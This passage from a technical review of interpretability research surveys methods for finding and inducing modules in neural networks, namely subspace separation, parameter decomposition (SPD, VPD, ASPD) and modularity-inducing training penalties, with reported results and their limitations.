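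| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons sorted by their variance in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Training the method to find a better grouping of neurons raised the tanh result only to 0.08, so a poor choice of neurons doesn't explain the zero. The separation in the tanh network is real but incomplete. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the right direction, so random responses would be right about a fifth of the time. A complete loss of both tasks would therefore give an index of roughly 0.8, and of the two networks, only the softplus network comes close to that.

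The two tasks were also chosen because they have little in common. Saha and colleagues tried DM1 with two related tasks, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the best settings, the index never rose above about 0.05 in either network, probably because the tasks share a motif, since all three require comparing two stimuli. That comparison could well be a module, but a method that divides a network by task can't isolate it.

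### Images and sentences

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of examples that share one property and differ in another. To separate content from style, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. One block had to give similar values to the same scene in different styles, and the other had to give similar values to different scenes in the same style. To separate meaning from syntax, they paired sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words.

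The abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, but the reported tests for these models use nearest-neighbour retrieval. The researchers took 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes in 100 styles, and found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace by the number in the content subspace, and did the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the ratios for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

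| Level | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Regrouped neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models followed the same pattern. The exception was the ResNet family, where even the general map gave ratios below 1.3.

In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the general map also did better than regrouping neurons. The meaning subspace found a sentence with the right structure only about 6 percent as often as the syntax subspace did. The syntax subspace found a paraphrase about a third as often as the meaning subspace did. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the second result is partly unsurprising, because paraphrases often share words.

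Like probing, retrieval shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. For example, in the motion and colour networks, a single direction accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in the motion evidence, and another did about as well for colour, but ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The recurrent-network results are therefore evidence of functional modules, while the image and language results are evidence about how models arrange information. As a next step, Saha and colleagues list tests of behaviour, such as whether removing content harms object recognition but not judgements of texture.

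### Whether the search creates the separation

A more flexible search finds separations more easily, so a better score from the general map isn't by itself evidence of better modules. The training procedure also favors more flexible levels. The general map starts from the best rotation, and every 100 rounds the researchers estimate how selective the blocks are and keep the best version so far. The final scores, however, come from new trials.

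Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to match an algorithm even to untrained language models. Their results for linear maps are more reassuring, because the match improved roughly as a Pythia model learned the task during training. Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, so their matches can't come from the flexibility of nonlinear ones.

Saha and colleagues also ran several controls:

- In the motion and colour networks, they replaced each learned map with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.001.
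- They trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers for motion and colour. The average index was 0.01, and no map did as well as the original one for its network.
- They shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base. Both ratios stayed close to 1.
- They tried to separate the exact content of an image from the digit it showed. This should be impossible, because the content determines the digit, and the method didn't separate them.

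The shuffled answers are the most useful of these controls, because the search had the same freedom as before and still found nothing. Together with the related tasks that wouldn't separate, they make it unlikely that the method can split any network in any way a researcher chooses. But none of the controls uses an untrained network. That would be a good check on the retrieval results, because style depends partly on colours and textures, which might be easy to separate before a model has learned anything. It wouldn't help with the ablation results, since an untrained network has no accuracy to lose.

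Even an intervention that changes the output can be misleading. Suppose one neuron is 1 or −1 depending on some feature but doesn't affect the output, while a second neuron is always 0 but would change the output if its value changed. The output therefore doesn't depend on the feature. But if a researcher swaps the values along the direction (1, 1) between two runs, the activations (−1, 0) become (0, 1). The second neuron's new value changes the output, so the direction seems to carry the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and reports that it also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension. Ablating the direction (1, 1) would change the second neuron's value too. Saha and colleagues train their blocks to contain the answers, not to change the output, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

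### From two functions to the whole space

Separating two functions leaves most of a network unexplained. In the motion and colour networks, one block of 15 dimensions per function was enough for nearly the full effect, and the other 226 of the 256 dimensions made up the leftover block. Removing that block lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so it contains or supports something that both need. Saha and colleagues don't yet know how it is organised, or whether their method works for more than two functions.

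The method also can't discover a function that nobody has thought of. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to divide the whole space without choosing functions in advance. They look for a rotation that puts each example close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. In the digit network, a subspace that held only the left digit would have ten clusters of examples, one per digit, while a subspace that mixed both digits would have a hundred. With the same number of examples, each of the ten clusters would be more crowded, so the nearest neighbours would usually be closer. Their method starts with many small subspaces and merges any two that still share a lot of information.

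In GPT-2 Small, different subspaces encoded the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic, and they usually kept these roles across inputs. Huang and Hahn also swapped activations one subspace at a time to locate five pieces of information that earlier studies had shown the model uses. They scored how concentrated the effects were, from 0 if all subspaces mattered equally to nearly 1 if only one did. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because they report its best settings.

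They found something close to a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger language model. Each prompt stated a falsehood, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for the prize. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from memory, and it copied about 60 percent of the time. When they replaced its activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a run with an invented name, it copied every time. Swapping the same subspace had no effect when the swap was designed to disrupt copying. Swapping a different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Saha and colleagues lack this kind of causal evidence for language models. However, nobody has worked out the full circuits for either copying or recall.

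Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are at right angles to each other, an assumption that would have completely hidden the separation in the motion and colour networks.

Huang and Hahn compare their subspaces to the variables in a program. In a transformer, these variables are in the residual stream, so they may describe the links between modules better than they describe the modules themselves. A researcher who finds a subspace for the previous token learns what later heads can read, but not which weights put the token there or what those heads do with it.

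## Splitting weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* starts from a network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for components that add up to the weights, where the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

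### Two pieces of a small matrix

A layer's weights form a matrix, and the simplest piece of a matrix has *rank one*. Such a piece has a read direction v and a write direction u. It multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in v, adds up the results, and outputs u multiplied by the total. For example, with semicolons separating the rows,

[4, −2; 3, 1] = [1, 1; 2, 2] + [3, −3; 1, −1].

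The first piece reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 2). The second reads along (1, −1) and writes along (3, 1).

| Input | First piece | Second piece | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 × (1, 2) = (4, 8) | 0 × (3, 1) = (0, 0) | (4, 8) |
| (1, −1) | 0 × (1, 2) = (0, 0) | 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2) | (6, 2) |

Each of these inputs needs only one piece, but both pieces use all four weights, so a mask that keeps or removes individual weights couldn't separate the two operations.

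Another way to split the matrix is by column, into [4, 0; 3, 0] + [0, −2; 0, 1]. These pieces also add up to the matrix, but each input in the table would need both of them. The column split would be better for a network whose inputs were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1). So the best pieces depend on the inputs the network receives as well as on its weights.

### The aims and the training loss

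Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three aims:

- *Faithfulness*: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: the network uses as few pieces as possible on each input.
- *Simplicity*: each piece covers as few matrices, and has as low a rank, as possible. Without this aim, the whole network could count as a single piece.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, earlier in 2025. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so a hundred pieces took as much memory as a hundred networks. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered, ran the network with only the top k, and adjusted the pieces to bring the output closer to the original. It found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the right k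 for a real network in advance.

*Stochastic parameter decomposition* uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix, which takes far less memory. It also replaces the gradients with a more direct test, in which an input doesn't need a piece if removing any amount of that piece leaves the output unchanged. Small networks estimate each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

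m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength. For the input (2, 2) above, the second piece can have g = 0 because it outputs zero at any strength. The first piece needs g = 1, since weakening it would change the output.

Training adjusts the pieces and their importances together to reduce

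(W − sum of the pieces)² + β₁ × (change in the output) + β₂ × (sum of gᵖ),

where W is the original matrix and β₁, β₂ and p are settings. The first term makes the pieces add up to W. The second penalises a low importance for any piece the input needs. The third pushes every importance towards zero, because otherwise the method could simply give every piece an importance of 1. (The full loss has one more term, which masks one layer at a time.) Simplicity needs no term because every piece has rank one by design. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that were too hard for its predecessor.

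### Removing pieces in any combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model. It explains why removing all the unneeded pieces at once isn't a sufficient test. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example that gives the right output for that example alone, then add one more piece so that the total matches the original weights. With only the example's own piece switched on, the output would be perfect, but the pieces would form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. Also switching on some of the other examples' pieces would reveal the problem, because it would ruin the output.

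Pieces can also cancel each other out. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same number, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the number by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both pieces as necessary.

Random masking tests many combinations of pieces but seldom the most damaging ones. Suppose a thousand unneeded pieces each push an output up or down by 0.01, with about half pushing each way. Removing a random half of them typically changes the output by about 0.2, but removing only those that push upwards changes it by 5. The new method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, or VPD, therefore also trains on masks that an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage. Requiring complete protection against such masks would be too strict, because the optimiser could add up harmless noise from parts the network isn't using. To test a finished decomposition, the researchers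 make the optimiser use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

They also added a penalty on pieces that many inputs need. Suppose one rank-one piece does two unrelated jobs. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the number of pieces each input needs, so the earlier loss doesn't favour the split. The new penalty does, as long as different inputs need the two halves. It is s log₂(1 + s) for a piece needed at s positions in the text, which comes to 666 for one piece with s = 100, but only 567 in total for two pieces with s = 50.

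### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers split the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers into pieces, but not the matrices that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. A second transformer used the model's activations to estimate how important each piece was at each position. The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces, and training left about 10,000 in use. On average, the model needs 205 pieces at each position in a text.

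The last column of this table shows how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

| Pieces used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces add up to the original almost exactly, but keeping only the 205 needed pieces gives a noticeably worse model. Results are weaker still under the most damaging masks. After 20 steps of searching for such masks, the predictions differ from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps they differ by 40. The model's output therefore still depends on some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand an unlimited search, but they expect a better one could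 withstand much more searching than this one does.

More encouragingly, the number of pieces in use hardly depends on the number allowed, so VPD doesn't seem to produce extra pieces just because more are allowed. The researchers allowed between half and four times as many as in the main experiment, and each time found 6,500 to 7,000 pieces that became active at least once in a million tokens. They compared this with *transcoders*, which imitate MLP layers using sparse features. Transcoders used nearly all the features available, often by dividing a broad feature into narrower ones.

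### Tracing a pronoun and a bracket

An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each of them. Separate matrices compute the queries and keys. In the model's second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix are active on nearly every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly. Because the two pieces do one job across several heads, analyzing each head as a unit would have meant describing that job several times.

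Other pieces are more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but matters mostly when an earlier "it" or "there" activates a matching key piece. Together, the two pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", although they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The researchers also traced whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough to produce this answer. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. But when the optimiser chooses the strengths of all the other pieces, the probability falls below 0.0005.

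A search that allowed for such masks kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't stop other pieces from producing something else. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the research that finds circuits by masking has the same weakness. If so, the small circuits in those studies are enough to produce an answer, but much more of the model affects it.

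For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 pieces, of which 95 were also in the princess circuit at the same positions. This overlap makes sense because the two sentences need nearly the same steps. The shared pieces include those that detect the verb, but not those that carry the information that the subject is female. Running the princess sentence with the six main pieces from the prince sentence gave "his", which suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default.

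In a third example, the model has to close an angle bracket after "u , v", and it gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two late pieces reduced this to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model then gave other closing symbols a higher probability, so these pieces seem to specify which bracket to close. The full circuit has 158 pieces, many of them for closing brackets and similar symbols, and the paper describes only part of how they interact.

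They also edited a piece that is active at the start of emoticons. Changing its write direction to point towards the letter "o" made the model much more likely to complete an emoticon as a surprised face. Ordinary retraining of the same matrix worked better with 947 examples. With only ten, it disturbed nearby text less but other text more. The researchers say they chose this task because it suited their method, so the result shows only that such edits are possible.

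### Grouping pieces into modules

A rank-one piece belongs to one matrix and reads one direction, which is too little for most jobs a person would want to name. Even the simple "it is" detector needs a query piece and a key piece. This makes clustering the step that turns fine pieces into modules, or *weight components*. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces by how often the same positions need them, whereas spectral clustering groups neurons by the strength of their connections. Their method tries to reduce

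s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + … + s_k(log₂ k + αr_k),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions that need at least one piece from group i, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in the group. The term log₂ k is the cost of saying which group a position needs, and αr is the cost of describing that group.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so log₂ k is about 13.3, and two of them contain one piece each. Each piece is needed at 100 positions, and at 50 of these both are needed. Kept apart, they cost 200 × (13.3 + α). Merged, they are needed at 150 positions and cost 150 × (13.3 + 2α). Merging is cheaper if α is below about 6.6. More generally, if c is the share of one piece's positions that also need the other, merging two equally common pieces pays when

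α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂ k)/2.

The setting α therefore controls how fine-grained the explanation is. With α at 6.6, pieces merge if they occur together more than half the time, while α at 60 raises that threshold to about 90 percent. The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges one of the pairs that give the lowest value of the objective it minimizes, choosing with some randomness so that an early mistake matters less. It continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

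There is little evidence yet about how well this works. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because they could usually interpret single pieces. One group they mention sensibly combines pieces from two attention layers that respond to opening angle brackets. The method compares pieces only at the same position, so it would miss the connection between a key piece active on "it" and a query piece active on "is".

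A deeper problem is that clustering by shared use finds pieces that take part in the same computation, so it can miss a module made of alternatives that do one job between them. In the digit-adding network, the two readers and the adder all work on every input. If c is 1 for their pieces, the formula favours merging them whatever the value of α, and the three modules become one. Meanwhile, an input with clear digits needs only one of the pair-by-pair adder's neurons, so c is 0 for any two of them and grouping them gains almost nothing. To find a module of this kind, a researcher would need to compare what the pieces read and write.

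### Nearly half a million pieces of GPT-2 small

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) presents ASPD, a method that uses information about what weights read and write. ASPD learns a set of sparse features from the model's activations and ties each rank-one piece to one feature, so that the piece is switched on only when the feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which gives a more direct training signal in deep models than VPD's use of the model's final output.

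Cao and colleagues used ASPD to split each of the 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces, for a total of 442,368. About 32 pieces per matrix are active on each token, or roughly 2,300 in the whole model. The researchers then looked for the known circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Earlier research had described this circuit only in terms of attention heads.

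In an early head, they found a piece that writes a signal for repeated names. This piece and another, from a head that detects repeated patterns, were among the strongest contributors to an inhibition head, which steers later heads away from the repeated name. Inside the inhibition head, a query piece for prepositions and a key piece for names help direct attention from the final "to" to the second "John". Subtracting both pieces from the weights greatly weakened this attention. The pieces add detail to the known circuit by showing what several of its heads respond to and pass on.

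The researchers used the known circuit as a guide, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have found the circuit without that guide. They also judged these edits by changes in attention, not by whether the model still answered "Mary". Some pieces are also too general to explain how the model chooses between Mary and Anna. In one of the heads that copy the answer, the most important piece represents women in general, and the researchers found none specific to Mary.

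Cao and colleagues also compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. A judge model had to find the odd one out among five pieces of text, a task with a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly. For Qwen3 8B, it was right 57 percent of the time with ASPD's components and 22 percent with VPD's. Removing the ASPD components most related to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, but the chosen feature still accounted for only about 5 percent of the total change in features. VPD may need different settings for each model, but adjusting how many components it used didn't improve its results much.

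These gains came partly from dropping requirements that VPD imposes. ASPD's pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and training doesn't require that every combination of them be removable. Adding the second requirement to a closely related method lowered its score on GPT-2 small from 54 to 18 percent. Pieces that are easy to label may therefore describe the weights less accurately. Subtracting one from the weights still changes the model itself, but the remaining weights are not the sum of the other pieces.

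### Stability, cost and comparison with neurons

If a network had one correct set of pieces, different runs of the same method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from different random starting points and compared each piece with its closest match in another run. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The write directions averaged 0.48 and the read directions 0.52, up from about 0.13 before training. Whole pieces averaged 0.28, because both directions have to match, and clustering them into weight components raised this only to 0.32. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 for one type and 0.61 for another.

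The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, it would be harder to treat a group of pieces as a module of the network itself. It would be useful to test whether pieces from different runs lead to the same explanation of a behaviour and the same predictions about the effects of an edit. Sun and Toneva's comparisons of whole models suggest that an algorithm can stay the same when its parts change.

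The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The transformer that estimates importance in VPD has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It trained on a quarter as many tokens. If computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much as training the original model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train on separate batches of target text and other text, with a stronger penalty for using pieces on the other text. Focusing on one kind of behaviour could save work when a researcher doesn't need to explain the whole model.

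It also isn't clear that the pieces are easier to describe than neurons. The small model has 12,288 MLP neurons and about 10,000 pieces in use, but the pieces also cover attention, which the neurons don't. GPT-2 small has twelve times as many ASPD pieces as MLP neurons. Some VPD pieces have two unrelated functions, one when their reading is positive and another when it is negative, much like the two poles that Cammarata counts separately. Nobody has compared these pieces with neurons on the same behaviours in the same model.

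Pieces in an MLP layer still interact at its neurons. Because neurons are nonlinear, one piece's effect on a neuron depends on what other pieces contribute. The arrows in the pronoun and bracket circuits show how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but they aren't enough to calculate the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues have early evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could be. Until someone can describe the interactions, a list of pieces leaves out part of the computation, even if every piece has a clear label.

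## Training networks to form modules

The methods described so far look for modules in a network that is already trained. Researchers can also change the training so that modules form, usually by penalising connections that a modular network wouldn't need. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that standard training tends not to find modular solutions, even for tasks that have them. In its experiments, modular wiring appeared when the neurons had noise that grew with their activity, but not when they had no noise or noise of a constant size. A fixed penalty that imitates the noise had a similar effect.

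Researchers have found it fairly easy to train networks to form separate groups of neurons, but much harder to get groups whose jobs a person can describe.

### Early attempts

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tried two ways of lowering a network's n-cut. One adds a penalty based on the eigenvectors that spectral clustering uses. Each eigenvector has a number called its eigenvalue, and low eigenvalues mean that the network is easy to divide. The lowest eigenvalue is always zero. In the earlier four-node example, the next is 0.2, the same as the best n-cut. The researchers penalised the second-, third- and fourth-lowest eigenvalues. They also gave every hidden neuron's incoming weights the same overall size, because otherwise rescaling neurons could change the score without changing what the network computes.

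The tests of the penalty used small MLPs that read digits of 7 by 7 pixels. After pruning, networks trained with the penalty had an average n-cut of 5.51, compared with 7.11 without it, but their accuracy on new images was 89.6 percent instead of 93.4 percent. Before pruning, the penalised networks had a higher average n-cut than shuffled versions of themselves, 8.93 compared with 8.14. At that stage, the penalty had made the networks easier to divide by changing the sizes of the weights, not by arranging them well.

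The other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplies weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and then trains as usual. In pruned MLPs, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, and accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed (98.3 instead of 98.4 percent). The method had much less effect in convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues didn't test whether the groups in either experiment had separate functions.

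### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler score for each weight matrix:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

If the weights inside two clusters are 3 and 3 and the weights between them are 1 and 1, C is (3² + 3²)/(3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = 18/20 = 0.9. With k equal clusters and no structure, C is about 1/k. Training minimises the usual error minus λC, where λ sets how much clustering matters. The researchers fixed the clusters in advance by cutting each layer into equal groups of neighbouring neurons, usually four groups per layer. They also tried starting from clusters that an algorithm had found, but the advantage disappeared during training.

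The penalty makes networks more clustered, as intended. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two passes of further training with the penalty raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every matrix completely clustered. It apparently used the same Fourier-based algorithm as before.

However, the clusters were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the unpenalised network also specialised in particular classes. A Gemma model trained on chemistry questions hardly specialised by topic with or without the penalty, and the version with the penalty performed worse. The paper is inconsistent about one GPT-2 experiment. The main text says that usually only one or two of the modular model's clusters can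 handle an example alone, while an appendix says that three often can.

The penalty made circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues used automated pruning to find the circuits that recognise each class in the CIFAR-10 networks, and these circuits had 61 percent more parameters, on average, without the penalty. By the paper's count, the penalised connections were less than half a percent of the network, so removing them can't explain the difference. A smaller circuit leaves less to study, but the paper didn't show that people found these circuits easier to understand. It also measured circuit size only in small image networks.

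They suggest that the penalty may work at the wrong level of detail. It is also limited because it treats each matrix separately. If one matrix keeps four groups apart and the next mixes them, the groups are separate for only one step. The researchers note that matching the clusters from one matrix to the next could extend a module over several layers.

### Better than shuffled, but still poorly separated

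Golechha and colleagues also report that ordinary training leaves clusters "highly enmeshed". When they used spectral clustering to divide a layer of a CIFAR-10 network in two, only about 60 percent of the squared weight fell inside the clusters, compared with 50 percent by chance. This seems to conflict with the finding that trained networks are often easier to divide than shuffled ones.

The two results use different standards. Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. Applying this to the results of Filan and colleagues, who used 12 clusters, gives:

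| Network | Share leaving clusters, trained | Share leaving clusters, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned MLP, handwritten digits | 74% | 77% |
| The same, trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Pruned small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 87% | 84% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24% | 24% |

VGG-16's score is more than 20 standard deviations below the average for shuffled versions of the network, but about two thirds of its connection strength still crosses between clusters. For someone who wants to study each cluster separately, the share that crosses matters more than the comparison with shuffled networks.

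Inception-V3 has much better separated clusters, but its shuffled versions score almost the same, so its architecture explains nearly all of the separation. The arrangement of layers can't improve the score that Golechha and colleagues use, because that score is computed for one matrix at a time. The table also shows that not every trained network scores better than its shuffled versions.

### Penalising long connections

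Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, train agents to play simple games on a grid, without deciding in advance which neurons belong together. In one game, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, one of them three-dimensional, it has to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network receives the positions of objects relative to the agent, passes them through two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and chooses a direction.

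The researchers give each neuron a position on a plane, with one row for each layer. Apart from an adjustable constant, a weight w between neurons at distance d costs

log(d|w| + 1).

Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower for one strong connection than for several weak ones with the same total weight. At a distance of 1, the penalty is 2 log 2 = 1.39 for two weights of 1, but log 3 = 1.10 for one weight of 2. During training, the algorithm also swaps the positions of strongly connected neurons when this lowers the total penalty. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it can shorten an important connection so that the penalty doesn't remove it. The networks were most modular when trained with both the distance penalty and the swaps.

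As the penalty increased, the networks separated by direction of movement. Horizontal coordinates, for example, ended up near the outputs for left and right. To identify the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm, which repeatedly regroups neurons to increase Q. The standard version often split a module between layers, partly because inputs connect to so many neurons. The new version leaves out the inputs at first and later adds each one to the group it is most strongly connected to. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this increases the sum of two scores, one for the share of connection strength inside the groups and one for how well the groups match those found from correlations in activity.

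To test what a module does, the researchers then disabled it by replacing all its parameters with −50 and counted the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional game, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In the key game, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. Reversing the signs of that module's parameters instead made the agent move the wrong way. Before the reversal, the agent's up and down moves led to success 37 times as often as to failure. Afterward, they led to failure 103 times as often as to success.

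A person can describe what these modules do, and the interventions support the descriptions. But the task makes the modules unusually easy to find, since the inputs and outputs are already separated by direction. An agent that received the grid as an image would first have to compute the coordinates.

The drop in performance also depended on the task. When modules first appeared, the agent's success rate fell by only 0.8 percent in the key game, but by 11.4 and 12.5 percent in the obstacle games, probably because obstacles can't be handled one direction at a time. An obstacle one column to the right blocks the agent only if it is in the same row, so the module for horizontal moves needs vertical information. As the penalty increased, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. In the key game, both modules kept using the input that identifies the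 right key. Penalising a connection that the task needs either lowers performance or leaves the modules connected.

### Modules that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, control which neurons the network uses for each input instead of penalising weights. They divide a layer into groups and measure how strongly each group responds to an image. Only the group with the strongest response stays active, and the others output zero.

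Left alone, one group could win every time and learn faster because it receives all the training. To prevent this, the method converts the strengths of the responses into probabilities and adds

α × (average entropy for each image − entropy of the average)

to the training error. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With four groups, it is 0 when one group is certain to win and ln 4, or about 1.39, when all are equally likely. If every image clearly chooses one group and the choices are evenly divided, the expression in brackets is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. If every image chooses the same group, it is 0 − 0 = 0, and if no image has a preference, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. The lowest score therefore goes to clear but varied choices. This term doesn't use the images' class labels.

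On 100 classes from ImageNet, a small convolutional network with one layer divided into four modules classified 57.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 58.8 percent for an ordinary network. The *mutual information* between an image's class and its module, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was about 18 times higher in the modular network, at 0.649 compared with 0.036, out of a maximum of 1.39. This comparison favors the method, because ordinary training doesn't encourage a network to concentrate its response to an image in one group. The clusterability penalty from Golechha and colleagues gave similar accuracy, 57.7 percent, but mutual information of only 0.049.

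Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. To test whether the modules mattered for these classes, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most and ablated each module. The table shows how much more accuracy fell on a module's own classes than on the others, in percentage points:

| Training | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
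|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, the modules that formed by competition were hardly more specific than arbitrary groups in an ordinary network, despite the large rise in mutual information. They were more specific in the third layer. The clusterability penalty produced larger differences in the second layer, but a few of its modules accounted for most of the classes, whereas competition divided the classes almost evenly among modules. Even with competition, ablating a module lowered accuracy on other classes by 9 to 11 points. Ablation should affect only the images that use a module, so many images from those other classes must have used it too.

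As with the topic modules that ULCMOD found in language models, knowing that a module handles dogs doesn't explain how it recognises them.

Most experiments also divide only one layer, and none divides more than three. Rossigneux and Haroun say this isn't enough to claim modular computation throughout a network, because that would require connected chains of modules. Dividing the first of the three fully connected layers reduced accuracy more than dividing the later ones, perhaps because many classes still depend on the same features at that point. The method worked on one or two layers of a ResNet and a small image transformer with little change in accuracy, but the researchers haven't tried it on language models.

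Training with only one module active was essential. When every module was active during training and only the strongest was used afterwards, the modules still specialised by class, but they depended on each other and didn't work well alone.

### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They don't try to form modules. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually during roughly the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about one weight in a thousand. They also limit how many activations can be nonzero, usually to a quarter.

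The models learn Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a fixed level of performance with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing these smaller circuits from the full model severely damaged performance on the tasks.

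One circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, so the model can choose the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two levels of a nested list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to measure depth. More text dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list incorrectly. The circuit and the complete model both did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction of a failure on new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size.

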